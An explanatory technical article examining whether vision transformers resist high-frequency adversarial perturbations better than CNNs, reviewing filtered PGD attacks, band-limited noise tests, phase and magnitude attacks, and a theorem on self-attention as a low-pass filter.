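# Robustness of vision transformers to high-frequency perturbations and spurious cues

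## Image frequencies, patches and the argument to be tested

A vision transformer (ViT) is an image model that cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector of numbers and mixes those vectors by an operation called self-attention. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as an alternative to the convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small learned filters over the picture and dominated computer vision at the time. Someone with access to either kind of model can compute a change to a photograph that is too slight for a person to notice but makes the model name the wrong object.

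Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, argued that ViTs are harder to fool in this way than CNNs because CNNs learn more of the fine, fast-varying patterns in images. On their account, these patterns predict labels without meaning anything, and an attacker can easily alter them. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, still gives a similar explanation, crediting the robustness of ViTs to a preference for overall shape over fine texture. It also warns that early comparisons often set large, heavily pre-trained transformers against smaller CNNs.

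### An image as a sum of waves

A computer stores a grey picture as a grid of brightness values, usually whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour picture has three such grids. A row of four pixels with the values 10, 12, 10, 12 equals a constant 11, the average brightness, plus a wave that lowers the first pixel by 1, raises the second by 1, and so on. This wave repeats every two pixels, which is the fastest that a pixel grid can hold. A row of 10, 10, 12, 12 has the same average but a slower wave, which repeats every four pixels.

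Any row of pixels, however irregular, splits up like this. The Fourier transform finds the amplitude and position of each wave, and its inverse adds the waves back together to recover the original pixels. In two dimensions each wave also has a direction, and the textbook page *Fourier Image Analysis* compares the result to waves on the ocean. High-frequency content is the part of an image that changes over a few pixels, such as edges, fine texture and noise. Low-frequency content is the broad distribution of light and shade, and in ordinary photographs its waves have much larger amplitudes.

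An edge contains slow waves as well as fast ones. Eight pixels with the values 10, 10, 10, 10, 12, 12, 12, 12 are the sum of the constant 11, a wave that repeats every eight pixels, and a second wave, about two-fifths as large, that repeats roughly every 2.7 pixels. Removing the faster wave blurs the edge but does not erase it, because the jump in the middle shrinks from two grey levels to one and the rest of the rise spreads over the neighbouring pixels.

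Removing the fast waves in this way is low-pass filtering. More generally, a low-pass filter weakens fast variation relative to slow variation, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. A University of Michigan lecture demonstrates the simplest version on one row of an image by computing the waves, setting the fast ones to zero and adding up the rest. On the row 10, 12, 10, 12, a low-pass filter of this kind leaves 11, 11, 11, 11, and the matching high-pass filter leaves −1, +1, −1, +1.

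How much a person can still see in a filtered photograph depends on where the filter cuts. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) filtered photographs severely. Their low-pass versions looked like "simple globs of color", and their high-pass versions were so faint that the researchers had to rescale the pixel values before anything showed. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) used a much higher cutoff. On pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, one of their settings treated only waves shorter than about 2.7 pixels as high-frequency. At that setting, the low-frequency part looked almost identical to the original, and a person could barely perceive the high-frequency part. "High-frequency" therefore has no fixed boundary, and two experiments that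 use the term may have removed quite different parts of the image.

### Patches, tokens and filters

A ViT with the usual settings cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, with 14 along each side and 196 in all. Each patch of a colour image holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model multiplies these by a learned matrix, the same one for every patch, to produce a vector called the patch's token. In the "Base" model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, a token also has 768 numbers, so this first step doesn't have to discard fine detail inside a patch, and what it keeps depends on the learned matrix.

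The model then adds a vector to each token to mark the patch's position, and puts one extra token in front, whose final state is used to predict the label. The Base model passes these tokens through twelve layers. In each layer, self-attention updates every token by adding a weighted average of transformed copies of all the tokens, with weights that depend on the image. A small network then processes each token separately. Because the average covers the whole image, patches in opposite corners can affect each other from the first layer.

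A CNN processes an image in small neighbourhoods, using filters that are grids of weights. At every position, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the products, so the output is large where the pixels resemble the filter. A Georgia Tech lecture gives the example of a filter with rows (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 1). It returns 0 over an area of even brightness and 8 where the pixels on its left are 10 and those on its right are 12, so it responds to vertical edges. A CNN learns its weights in training, but every layer is designed from the start to work on neighbourhoods, and the network combines distant parts of the picture only after several layers. A ViT, by contrast, has to learn nearly all spatial relations between patches from data.

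A hybrid transformer combines the two designs by placing convolutions or other local modules before or among its attention layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues already tried one that made its tokens from the output of a CNN instead of from raw pixels.

### Attacks and two kinds of accuracy

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a model answer wrongly. "Small" usually means that no pixel value changes by more than a limit ε, called the radius of the attack. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, then |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i. An attacker can therefore change all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by the full ε, raising some and lowering others. Many tiny changes that each push the model's output in the same direction can add up to a large change in that output.

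Researchers generally rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, which makes one grey level 1/255, or about 0.0039. The smallest radius that Shao and colleagues used, 0.001, is about a quarter of a grey level, and the largest in their main comparison, 0.01, is about two and a half. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file would undo a change of a quarter of a level, because rounding to whole levels would restore every pixel. At that radius the test measures how sensitive the model's arithmetic is, but provides little evidence about the danger from a doctored photograph. Research on adversarial training, in which a model is trained on images altered to fool it as it learns, uses larger changes. Wang and colleagues describe 8/255, or eight grey levels, as a popular choice.

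Nobody can check every permitted change to an image, so an attack searches for one that makes the model fail. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that increases the model's error, then pulls back any value that has passed the limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) put PGD forward as the strongest attack of its type. AutoAttack, from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one search for the smallest change that causes an error, and one attack that uses only the model's outputs.

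Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack, so it can be interpreted only if the attack and its radius are stated. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robustness, because an attack can miss a harmful change that exists. When a model is extremely confident, for example, the gradient that PGD follows can round to zero, which stalls the attack even if the model is easy to fool. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but two, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points.

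That matters when comparing architectures, since a gap under PGD could come from PGD working badly on one of them. PGD remains the standard benchmark attack according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), but the more careful comparisons also report AutoAttack. Shao and colleagues used both, measuring clean accuracy on the full test set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and robust accuracy on 1,000 of its images. With 1,000 images, chance can move a robust accuracy near 50 per cent by about three points either way.

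### The argument in four premises

The last concept, the spurious cue, comes from outside the study of attacks. It is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not once conditions change. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the usual example in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, a set of bird pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear against water. A model can classify most of these pictures correctly by using the background, but then misclassify a waterbird on land. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes, using the same example, that whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. If the task were to recognise habitats, the water would be the relevant feature.

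Wang and colleagues connected fine detail with robustness before ViTs existed. They consider a photograph that a CNN classifies correctly and its low-pass version, which looks the same to a person but gets a different label from the network. If the low-pass version lies within the permitted radius of the original, it is an adversarial example, and the network cannot be both accurate and robust on that photograph. This argument is sound, but its condition is hard to meet when the radius is small. Low-pass filtering the row 10, 12, 10, 12 changes every pixel by one grey level, about four times a radius of 0.001, and almost any photograph has detail at least that strong. The proof therefore does not apply to very small attacks, and only experiments can show whether relying on fine detail makes a network less robust to them.

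Shao and colleagues carried the idea over to transformers. Their argument comes down to four premises:

1. ViTs respond less than CNNs to high-frequency perturbations.
2. Self-attention is the reason.
3. High-frequency patterns are spurious cues: they correlate with the labels but carry little meaning.
4. Modules that learn these patterns therefore raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy.

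The claim about high-frequency perturbations compares particular ViTs with particular CNNs. In the later revision of the paper, the CNNs include ConvNeXt, a 2022 model that borrows several features from transformers. The claim could hold even if a ViT relied heavily on fine patterns, provided the CNNs relied on them more. Research into which frequencies matter for which architecture continued in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025).

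Crediting self-attention with the difference is a causal claim, which is harder to establish. The intuition is that averaging removes alternation, since the equally weighted average of 10 and 12 is 11. But self-attention averages tokens, each of which represents 256 pixels, and it is not obvious that this smooths anything inside a patch. Shao and colleagues also compared publicly available models that their designers had trained and tuned separately, because a common recipe might favour one architecture. This choice is reasonable, but it lets training data and training method vary along with the architecture.

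A spurious cue such as a watery background misleads a model once the bird is photographed away from water, but a fine pattern may keep predicting the label in new photographs. Wang and colleagues said that the high-frequency part of an image can hold information that generalises from training images to test images although people cannot see it. Such a pattern would fail only if somebody tampered with it or if pictures began to come from a different source. Evidence that people cannot see a pattern therefore does not establish whether it is spurious.

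Extending the argument to added modules depends on all of the preceding claims. Shao and colleagues offered one possible explanation: modules that capture local structure help a model learn fine patterns that recur in the training set, which improves accuracy on unaltered images but reduces it under attack. But hybrids could show the same gains and losses for another reason. The patterns they learn might also be meaningful but easy to disturb, like the outline of a bird's beak.

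## Which frequencies fool a transformer, and how this is measured

Researchers have measured three different things to support the claim that ViTs respond less than CNNs to high-frequency perturbations. Some remove certain frequencies from photographs and record how many of the filtered photographs the model still classifies correctly. Others add noise in one frequency band to unfiltered photographs and record how far accuracy falls. The rest compute an adversarial perturbation and examine which frequencies it contains.

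### Three measurements that can disagree

Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying the amplitude of a slow wave by 1 and that of a fast wave by 10, then adding the two. In a certain photograph the slow wave has an amplitude of 100 grey levels and the fast wave an amplitude of 2. Filtering out the slow wave lowers the score by 100, while filtering out the fast wave lowers it by only 20, so a test on filtered images would suggest that the model relies mainly on low frequencies. A test with added noise would suggest the opposite, because one grey level of noise shifts the score by 1 if it falls on the slow wave and by 10 if it falls on the fast one. To shift the score as far as possible, an attacker limited to a fixed amount of energy (the sum of the squared changes) would put 99 per cent of it into the fast wave.

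In *Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021), Benz, Zhang and colleagues tested the models on filtered versions of 1,000 photographs from an earlier competition on adversarial attacks. CNNs lost accuracy more sharply than ViTs as more high-frequency content was removed, while ViTs declined most steeply when the filter removed low frequencies instead. The researchers concluded that ViTs rely more on low-frequency features. That is a fair conclusion about what the models need to name an object, but the test doesn't measure how a small disturbance in each band affects them, because photographs have much larger amplitudes at low frequencies.

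Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) note in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* that filtering and adding noise give different results in people as well as in neural networks. Noise and adversarial attacks can also give different results, because random changes mostly cancel out while an attack's changes add up.

### The filtered attack

Shao and colleagues tested their claim about high frequencies with an attack followed by a filter. They ran PGD for 40 steps against a model, with no restriction on frequency, then subtracted the original photograph to isolate the perturbation. They then applied the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a close relative of the Fourier transform that uses only cosine waves. For a 224 by 224 image, the DCT gives a 224 by 224 grid of coefficients, one for each wave, with the lowest frequencies in one corner and the highest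 in the opposite corner.

Next they multiplied the grid by a mask of ones and zeros. The low-pass mask keeps a square of 32 by 32 coefficients in the low-frequency area, and the high-pass mask keeps a square of 192 by 192 in the high-frequency area. The inverse transform turns the surviving coefficients back into pixel changes, which the researchers added to the original photograph before giving it to the model. In symbols, with x₀ for the original, M for the mask and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry:

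x_filtered = x₀ + IDCT( M ⊙ DCT( x_PGD − x₀ ) )

Only the perturbation is filtered, so the photograph keeps all its frequencies. On a grid of this size, the boundary between the squares corresponds to waves that repeat every 14 pixels, so "high-frequency" here covers everything from pixel-level noise to waves nearly as long as a patch is wide.

The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly at a radius of 0.01. S, B and L stand for small, base and large ViTs. ResNet-50 is a widely used 50-layer CNN, and the version marked "swsl" had extra training on 940 million public images.

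| Model | Unaltered images | Low-frequency part | High-frequency part | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6 | 59.8 | 40.4 | 1.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 | 0.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 50.2 | 47.5 | 1.8 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| ResNet50-swsl | 81.2 | 71.6 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 76.4 | 6.8 | 0.0 |

Under the high-frequency part of the perturbation, ViT-B/16 has an accuracy of 33.4 per cent and the ordinary ResNet-50 has 3.3 per cent, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Under the low-frequency part, the accuracies are 55.8 and 59.0 per cent, a difference that chance could produce on 1,000 images. The pattern is the same at the smallest radius, 0.001. ViT-B/16 has 66.3 per cent and the ResNet 47.7 per cent under the high-frequency part, compared with 71.9 and 75.0 per cent under the low-frequency part.

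However, the high-frequency part of the perturbation lowers the accuracy of all three ViTs more than the low-frequency part does, although the difference is small for ViT-L/16. The low-frequency part lowers ViT-L/16's accuracy by 29 percentage points, a larger drop than for any CNN in the table. The whole perturbation reduces every model's accuracy to almost zero, so ViT-B/16's accuracy against a real attacker at this radius would be well below 33.4 per cent.

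The filtered-attack results for ConvNeXt may come from a stronger attack than those for the ViTs, so the two may not be directly comparable. At radius 0.001, ConvNeXt's score under the whole perturbation is listed as 15.9 per cent. This equals its AutoAttack score elsewhere in the paper, whereas its PGD score is 42.4 per cent.

### What the filter can and cannot show

The low-pass mask keeps 1,024 of the 50,176 coefficients, or 2 per cent, and the high-pass mask keeps 36,864, or 73 per cent. Both masks discard the remaining quarter, which represents waves that vary quickly in one direction and slowly in the other, such as fine vertical stripes. If PGD spread its energy evenly over all coefficients, the typical pixel change would be six times as large in the high-frequency part as in the low-frequency part. Shao and colleagues inferred from the lower scores in the high band that CNNs are more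 sensitive to high frequencies than to low ones, but pixel changes that differ by about this much could produce the same result in a model equally sensitive to both.

Comparing two models within one band avoids most of this problem. Another problem is that PGD optimised each perturbation over all frequencies before the filter was applied. An attack on a ViT might put more of its energy into low frequencies because they work well against that model, leaving the high-frequency part weak. An attack restricted to high frequencies from the start would use the full allowed perturbation size on them and might be much more effective.

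The results at larger radii suggest that the filtered parts are poor attacks. A well-optimised attack cannot become less effective as its radius grows, because every change allowed at a small radius is still allowed at a large one. But when the radius increased from 0.01 to 0.1, the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on the low-frequency part rose slightly, from 59.0 to 61.5 per cent. ViT-B/16's accuracy fell only from 55.8 to 49.6 per cent, although a radius of 0.1 allows changes of 25 grey levels.

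A better design projects the perturbation into the chosen band at every step of PGD, so that the attack is optimised within the frequencies it will finally use. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) does this for vision-language models. At a radius of 8/255, the attack confined to low frequencies succeeded on 79 per cent of 400 samples, and attacks confined to high frequencies or free to use all of them were also highly effective. Low frequencies alone can therefore support an effective attack when it is optimised for them, but the figures do not transfer to ViT-B/16 because the models and radius differ from those used in 2021.

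*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019), however, found that restricting attacks to low frequencies gave a significant advantage against models with added defences, but not against undefended models like those in the table above. In its experiments, the advantage came from the low frequencies themselves, not from the smaller number of coefficients to search.

ViT-B/16 falls to 53.1 per cent at a radius of 0.003 and to 44.0 per cent at 0.005, so the radius must be about four times as large to bring it down to the level that the ResNet reaches at 0.001. If the two models were equally sensitive to high frequencies and weak remainders explained the whole gap in the high band, the high-frequency part of the ViT's perturbation would have to be about a quarter as large as the ResNet's, with a sixteenth of the energy. Nearly all of the ViT's perturbation would then lie outside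 the high band.

An experiment in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) makes this unlikely. It applied DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the model's answer, to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and computed the DCT of the resulting perturbations. The perturbations against a ViT spread over almost the entire spectrum, more so than those against a ResNet-50 or a larger CNN. DeepFool and PGD may produce different spectra, but a ViT's perturbations do appear to include high frequencies. The gap in the filtered attack is therefore probably real, though its exact size depends on the method.

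Shao and colleagues also displayed the outputs of each model's first block, and found obvious edges and lines in those of the CNNs but hardly any in those of ViT-B/16. However, to obtain outputs of the same size, they gave the CNNs images of 224 by 224 pixels and enlarged the ViT's images to 1,792 by 1,792. This eightfold enlargement stretches a wave that repeated every two pixels so that it repeats every 16, the width of a patch. The ViT therefore received images with almost no detail at the scale of a few pixels, so the lack of edges in its outputs is weak evidence of how it processes fine detail at its usual resolution.

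### Random noise in a single band

Random noise does not depend on the model, so testing with it avoids the difficulty of optimisation. In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) filtered random noise to a narrow band of frequencies, added it to the image and measured the fall in accuracy. They repeated this in steps from the lowest frequencies to the highest. Low-frequency noise harmed the ViT most, and high-frequency noise harmed the ResNet most.

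Park and Kim's test supports the claim that ViTs are less sensitive to high-frequency variation, and it has none of the filtered attack's weaknesses. It also suggests that this advantage comes with a weakness at low frequencies, where the filtered attack found little difference between ViT-B/16 and an ordinary ResNet-50.

Subramanian and colleagues ran a similar test on 76 networks and 14 people. They converted photographs to greyscale, cut the contrast to 20 per cent and added noise in bands one octave wide (an octave is a doubling of frequency). For each band they measured the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50 per cent, and they used these thresholds to estimate the range of frequencies in which noise interferes with recognition. In people the range is one octave wide. Among the networks, ViT-B had the narrowest range, at 2.30 octaves, or roughly fivefold in frequency. An adversarially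 trained ResNet-50 had the widest, at 5.98 octaves, or about 60-fold.

Robustness to random noise can differ from robustness to adversarial attacks. In a series of ResNet-50s with increasingly strong adversarial training, Subramanian and colleagues found that robustness to PGD attacks rose while noise became harmful over a wider range of frequencies, including ones that do not trouble people. Across all 76 networks, the width of this range did not significantly predict robustness to PGD. Park and Kim's test is therefore good evidence about noise, but applying its result to adversarial perturbations requires separate evidence.

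### Attacks on magnitude and phase

Kim, Kim and Lee argued in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2024) that standard attacks are biased against CNNs. These attacks change pixel values directly and tend to introduce high-frequency noise, to which CNNs are most vulnerable. A ViT might therefore look robust only because the attacks did not target its weaknesses.

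The way PGD works lends this some support. PGD moves every pixel up or down by the same step, regardless of the gradient's size at that pixel. If the gradient were a single low-frequency sine wave, this rule would turn it into a square wave, which has about a fifth of its energy at higher frequencies. PGD therefore introduces some high-frequency content even against a model that responds only to low frequencies.

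Kim and colleagues built attacks that change an image's Fourier transform instead of changing its pixels directly. The transform represents the image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Sliding the four-pixel wave in the row 10, 10, 12, 12 one pixel to the right gives 12, 10, 10, 12, which moves the edges but keeps the same average and magnitude. In a photograph, sharp outlines appear where many waves line up, so changing their phases shifts or blurs outlines without changing how much of each frequency the picture contains.

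Their magnitude attack multiplies the strength of each wave by an adjustable factor, their phase attack adds an adjustable shift to each wave's position, and their pixel attack adds a number to each pixel value. In every case a search adjusts these numbers to minimise

λ · (distance between the altered and original images) − (the model's error)

The distance is the L2 norm, the straight-line distance between the two images' pixel values. A larger λ keeps the altered image closer to the original, which makes the attack weaker. The researchers varied λ from 1 to 1,000,000 and attacked two ResNets and several transformers.

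To compare such different attacks, they measured how much each one changed the image, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels (dB). With pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(1/d), where d is the root-mean-square change per pixel value. A higher PSNR means a fainter change. A PSNR of 40 dB corresponds to a change of about 2.6 grey levels, 50 dB to 0.8 and 60 dB to 0.25. A PGD perturbation that changed every pixel value by the maximum allowed would have a PSNR of 40 dB at a radius of 0.01 and 60 dB at 0.001.

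Kim and colleagues could fool every model almost every time with a strong enough attack of any type, but how much they had to change the image varied. The pixel attack was the most efficient against the ResNets, while the phase attack was the most efficient against the plain ViTs. Under strong attacks, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel changes, but more vulnerable to changes in magnitude and phase.

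The ranking changed once the PSNR rose above roughly 45 to 50 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of 1.4 to 0.8 grey levels. Above that threshold, the ViTs were about as robust as the ResNets to changes in magnitude and phase, and the ResNets were more vulnerable to the pixel attack than every transformer. This resolves much of the apparent conflict with Shao and colleagues, whose smallest radius falls in this range. Both studies found that transformers resist pixel attacks better there.

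Kim and colleagues found that the phase attack changed mainly high frequencies for ResNet-50 and mainly low frequencies for the transformers, which matches the noise test. They then confined the attack to one band at a time. Changing only the highest frequencies was more effective against ResNet-50 than changing all of them. Against ViT-B, the attack on the highest frequencies was the least effective, and the unrestricted attack was the most effective. This is closer to a fair test of the claim about high frequencies than the filtered attack, because the search was confined to the band from the start.

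Phase attacks, however, are themselves biased toward low frequencies. Shifting a wave by a small angle changes the pixels in proportion to the wave's amplitude. A shift of one degree alters a pixel by up to about 0.9 grey levels if the amplitude is 50, but by less than 0.01 if it is 0.5. Since low-frequency waves are much stronger in ordinary photographs, a phase attack can make large changes at low frequencies and only limited ones at high frequencies. Its success against transformers is evidence that they are vulnerable to low-frequency changes, but weaker evidence that they resist high-frequency ones, because the attack cannot add fine detail where the photograph has almost none.

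The searches also did not always find the strongest attack. Against ResNet-50, an attack on all frequencies did worse than one confined to the highest frequencies, even though it could have made the same changes. Similarly, in the 2022 version of the paper, changing magnitude and phase together was weaker against transformers than changing only one of them, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of optimising more numbers at once. Some differences between attacks may therefore reflect how easily the search finds a good solution rather than how sensitive the model is.

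Kim and colleagues tried to explain why the phase attack is so strong. They changed an image in small, equal steps from its original to its attacked version and tracked the features that the model computed just before its final answer. ViT-B's features changed direction sharply along the path of the pixel attack but moved almost straight along the path of the phase attack. The researchers argue that sharp turns make it harder for an attack to push the model steadily towards a wrong answer. If this is correct, ViTs owe part of their robustness to pixel attacks to their irregular response to pixel changes, not to insensitivity to fine detail. Shao and colleagues ran PGD for more steps and found that the model's error still levelled off at a lower value for ViT-S/16 than for a small ResNet. Stopping too early therefore doesn't explain the difference, but the attack on the ViT may still have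 stalled before finding stronger perturbations.

Two further experiments compared the importance of phase and magnitude without any attack. In one, the researchers reduced all magnitudes by 90 per cent, and ViT-B still classified 85.6 per cent of the images correctly. The reduction only darkened the images, because it multiplied every pixel value by 0.1, so the result is less surprising than it sounds.

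The other, more informative experiment combined the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another. ViT-B's label matched the photograph that supplied the phases in 33.92 per cent of cases and the one that supplied the magnitudes in 0.26 per cent. For ResNet-50 the figures were 2.04 and 0.11 per cent, so nearly all its answers matched neither photograph. Both models rely more on phase than on magnitude, but only the ViT can often recognise an object when the phases are right and the magnitudes are wrong.

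Training can change which attack works best. DeiT-S, a small ViT trained partly to imitate a CNN's answers (distillation), was more vulnerable to the pixel attack than to the phase attack, like the ResNets and unlike the other transformers. A version trained without distillation was more vulnerable to the phase attack. Additional training on a larger dataset made a ViT-B more robust below 45 dB but more vulnerable above that level. Most of the transformers in the main comparison had this extra training and the ResNets did not, although Kim and colleagues report similar trends when all models were trained on the same dataset.

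The phase attack also fooled the ResNets once it was strong enough, and the ViTs did no worse than the ResNets under the faintest changes. *In Transformer We Trust?* therefore oversimplifies these findings when it states that CNNs remain relatively stable when phases change, while ViTs lose much of their accuracy even when the change is imperceptible.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (June 2025) compared CNNs and vision transformers across the whole range of frequencies. The researchers attacked four CNNs and three transformers using PGD with a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixel images), and repeated the test with other datasets and attacks. They passed the attacked images through a low-pass filter, raising the cutoff step by step, and compared each model's accuracy on these images with its accuracy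 on unattacked images filtered the same way. Blurring alone reduces accuracy, so the gap between the two accuracies is the part of the loss caused by the perturbation.

When only the lowest frequencies were kept, the gap for CNNs was close to zero. Their accuracy on attacked images rose to around 40 per cent as more frequencies were restored, then fell to zero once these included the high-frequency part of the perturbation. For transformers, the gap was already 10 to 20 percentage points at low frequencies and widened quickly as higher ones were added. The study concluded that the middle and high frequencies of a perturbation reduce accuracy in CNNs, while the low and middle frequencies do so in transformers. Results were similar for PGD, AutoAttack and two other attack methods.

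This extends the pattern that Kim and colleagues found with phase attacks to ordinary pixel attacks, so the weakness of transformers at low frequencies is not just a product of changing phases. But the experiment cannot show that transformers resist high-frequency perturbations. The filter always lets low frequencies through, and the transformer's accuracy has already fallen a long way by the time high frequencies are added, which hides any damage they could do alone. The radius is also so large that every undefended model ends at zero accuracy, so the experiment can show where models are vulnerable but not which is more robust.

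The same researchers used a cleaner method on a ResNet-18, exchanging frequency bands between an attacked image and its original so that the image kept all its detail and only the frequencies containing the perturbation varied. The harm came from the perturbation's middle and high frequencies when the network had standard training, and from its low and middle frequencies after adversarial training. A CNN can thus acquire the pattern that the study attributes to transformers even when its architecture stays the same.

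The frequencies of the perturbations that fool a ViT also depend on how it was trained. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) ran 20 steps of PGD at a radius of 4/255 against two ViT-B/16 models on ImageNet, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. They also included a simple classifier that used features from an image-generating model. They averaged the Fourier magnitudes of the perturbations over many images and found that those against the standard ViT were the most concentrated at middle frequencies. Earlier work had found that adversarial training reduces sensitivity to high frequencies and shifts it toward low ones.

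These spectra show where a perturbation is concentrated, but not how much harm each frequency does. Huang and colleagues scaled each spectrum to run from 0 to 1, which removes differences in overall size, and their ImageNet comparison included no CNN. The results still show that attackers can fool a ViT with more than low frequencies. When PGD could use any frequency, much of the perturbation it produced against the standard ViT was in the middle of the spectrum. This agrees with the 2025 finding that middle frequencies matter for both architectures.

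However, "middle" frequencies correspond to different sizes of detail in the two studies. A wave that fits four times across a 32-pixel CIFAR image repeats every eight pixels, while one that fits four times across a 224-pixel photograph repeats every 56. The results therefore match only in the general shape of the spectrum.

### How far the first premise holds

For small pixel perturbations and models with standard training, high-frequency changes reduce the accuracy of plain ViTs less than that of ResNets. The filtered attack and the random-noise test both show this, and because they have different weaknesses, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. The band-restricted phase attack adds some support, but it can make only limited changes at high frequencies.

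The original data show that ViTs still rely on fine patterns, since the high-frequency part of a perturbation cut ViT-B/16's accuracy from 75.7 to 33.4 per cent. Lower sensitivity to high frequencies also does not make transformers more robust in general, because an attacker can choose the frequencies, and the experiments on noise, phase and filtered attacks all showed that transformers are vulnerable to some lower ones. Under strong phase attacks, this weakness made them easier to fool than ResNets.

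The evidence for the premise also does not yet separate the effects of architecture from those of training. Distillation from a CNN changed which attack worked best against a ViT, and adversarial training shifted a CNN's vulnerability towards low frequencies. A more decisive test would run PGD within each frequency band from the first step, with equal energy in every band, on ViTs and CNNs trained on the same data with the same method. If the ViTs still resisted the high-frequency attack better, differences in training or in how the attack's energy was allocated could not explain the result.

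## Whether self-attention filters out high frequencies

Shao and colleagues credited self-attention with the ViT's lower sensitivity to high-frequency perturbations. A 2022 proof gives this idea some support, at least for attention on its own. However, other parts of a working ViT can cancel or reverse the effect, and the proof concerns differences between tokens, not fine patterns of pixels.

### Attention as a weighted average

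Let X be a table with one row for each token, and let W_Q, W_K and W_V be three learned matrices, known as the query, key and value matrices. Self-attention computes

P = (X W_Q)(X W_K)ᵀ / √d

A = softmax(P)

output = A X W_V

P contains a score for every pair of tokens, and dividing by √d, where d is the dimension of a token's vector, keeps the scores moderate. The softmax turns each row of scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the row's total, so all the weights are positive and each row of A sums to 1. Each output token is a weighted average of all the tokens after the value matrix has transformed them. A layer usually has several "heads" that do this in parallel with different matrices, and the layer adds up their results.

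Suppose there are two tokens, each holding a single number, and the value matrix changes nothing. Each token gives a weight of 0.7 to itself and 0.3 to the other. If the tokens are (1, 1), both averages are 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, so the pair stays the same. If they are (1, −1), the pair shrinks to (0.4, −0.4), because 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Any other pair is a mixture of these two. The pair (3, 1) has a mean of 2 and an alternation of 1, so one round of attention turns it into (2.4, 1.6). After twelve rounds, one for each layer of the Base model, the mean would still be 2, but the alternation would be about 60,000 times smaller.

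### The low-pass theorem

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, proved that something similar happens with any number of tokens and any scores. Take one number from every token to form a list z, and split it into two parts. DC[z] is the mean of the list, repeated for every token, and HC[z] is whatever remains. If A is any matrix produced by a softmax, then

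‖HC[Aᵗz]‖ / ‖DC[Aᵗz]‖ → 0 as t → ∞

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares and Aᵗ means applying A t times. Repeated attention thus leaves only the mean over tokens. (Lists like (1, −1), whose mean stays at zero, are an exception, because the ratio is undefined.)

The proof uses two properties of the softmax matrix. Each row sums to 1, so a list of equal numbers passes through unchanged. Every weight is also positive, so by the Perron–Frobenius theorem, every other component decays when the matrix is applied repeatedly. A real ViT computes new weights in each layer, but the product of several softmax matrices also has positive entries and rows that sum to 1, so the theorem still applies when a whole stack of layers is repeated.

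"High frequency" here means everything except the mean, which is broader than the usual sense. It includes even a slow gradient from a bright left side of the picture to a dark right side.

The theorem describes what happens in the long run, but a single round of attention can increase the differences between tokens. Suppose one of 196 tokens holds 1, another holds −1 and the rest hold 0. If half of the tokens attend almost entirely to the 1 and the other half to the −1, the output is close to 98 ones and 98 minus ones. The mean is still zero, but the sum of squares has risen from 2 to nearly 196.

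Wang, Zheng and colleagues also derived a limit on how much of HC can survive one round:

‖HC[output]‖ ≤ √( n·e^(2α) / (e^(2α) + n − 1) ) · ‖W_V‖ · ‖HC[X]‖

Here n is the number of tokens, α is the largest score in absolute value, and ‖W_V‖ is the norm of the value matrix, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. For 196 tokens and a largest score of 1, e² is about 7.39, so the fraction is 196 × 7.39 / 202.39, or about 7.16, and its square root is about 2.7. The bound therefore guarantees shrinking differences only if the norm of the value matrix is below about 0.37.

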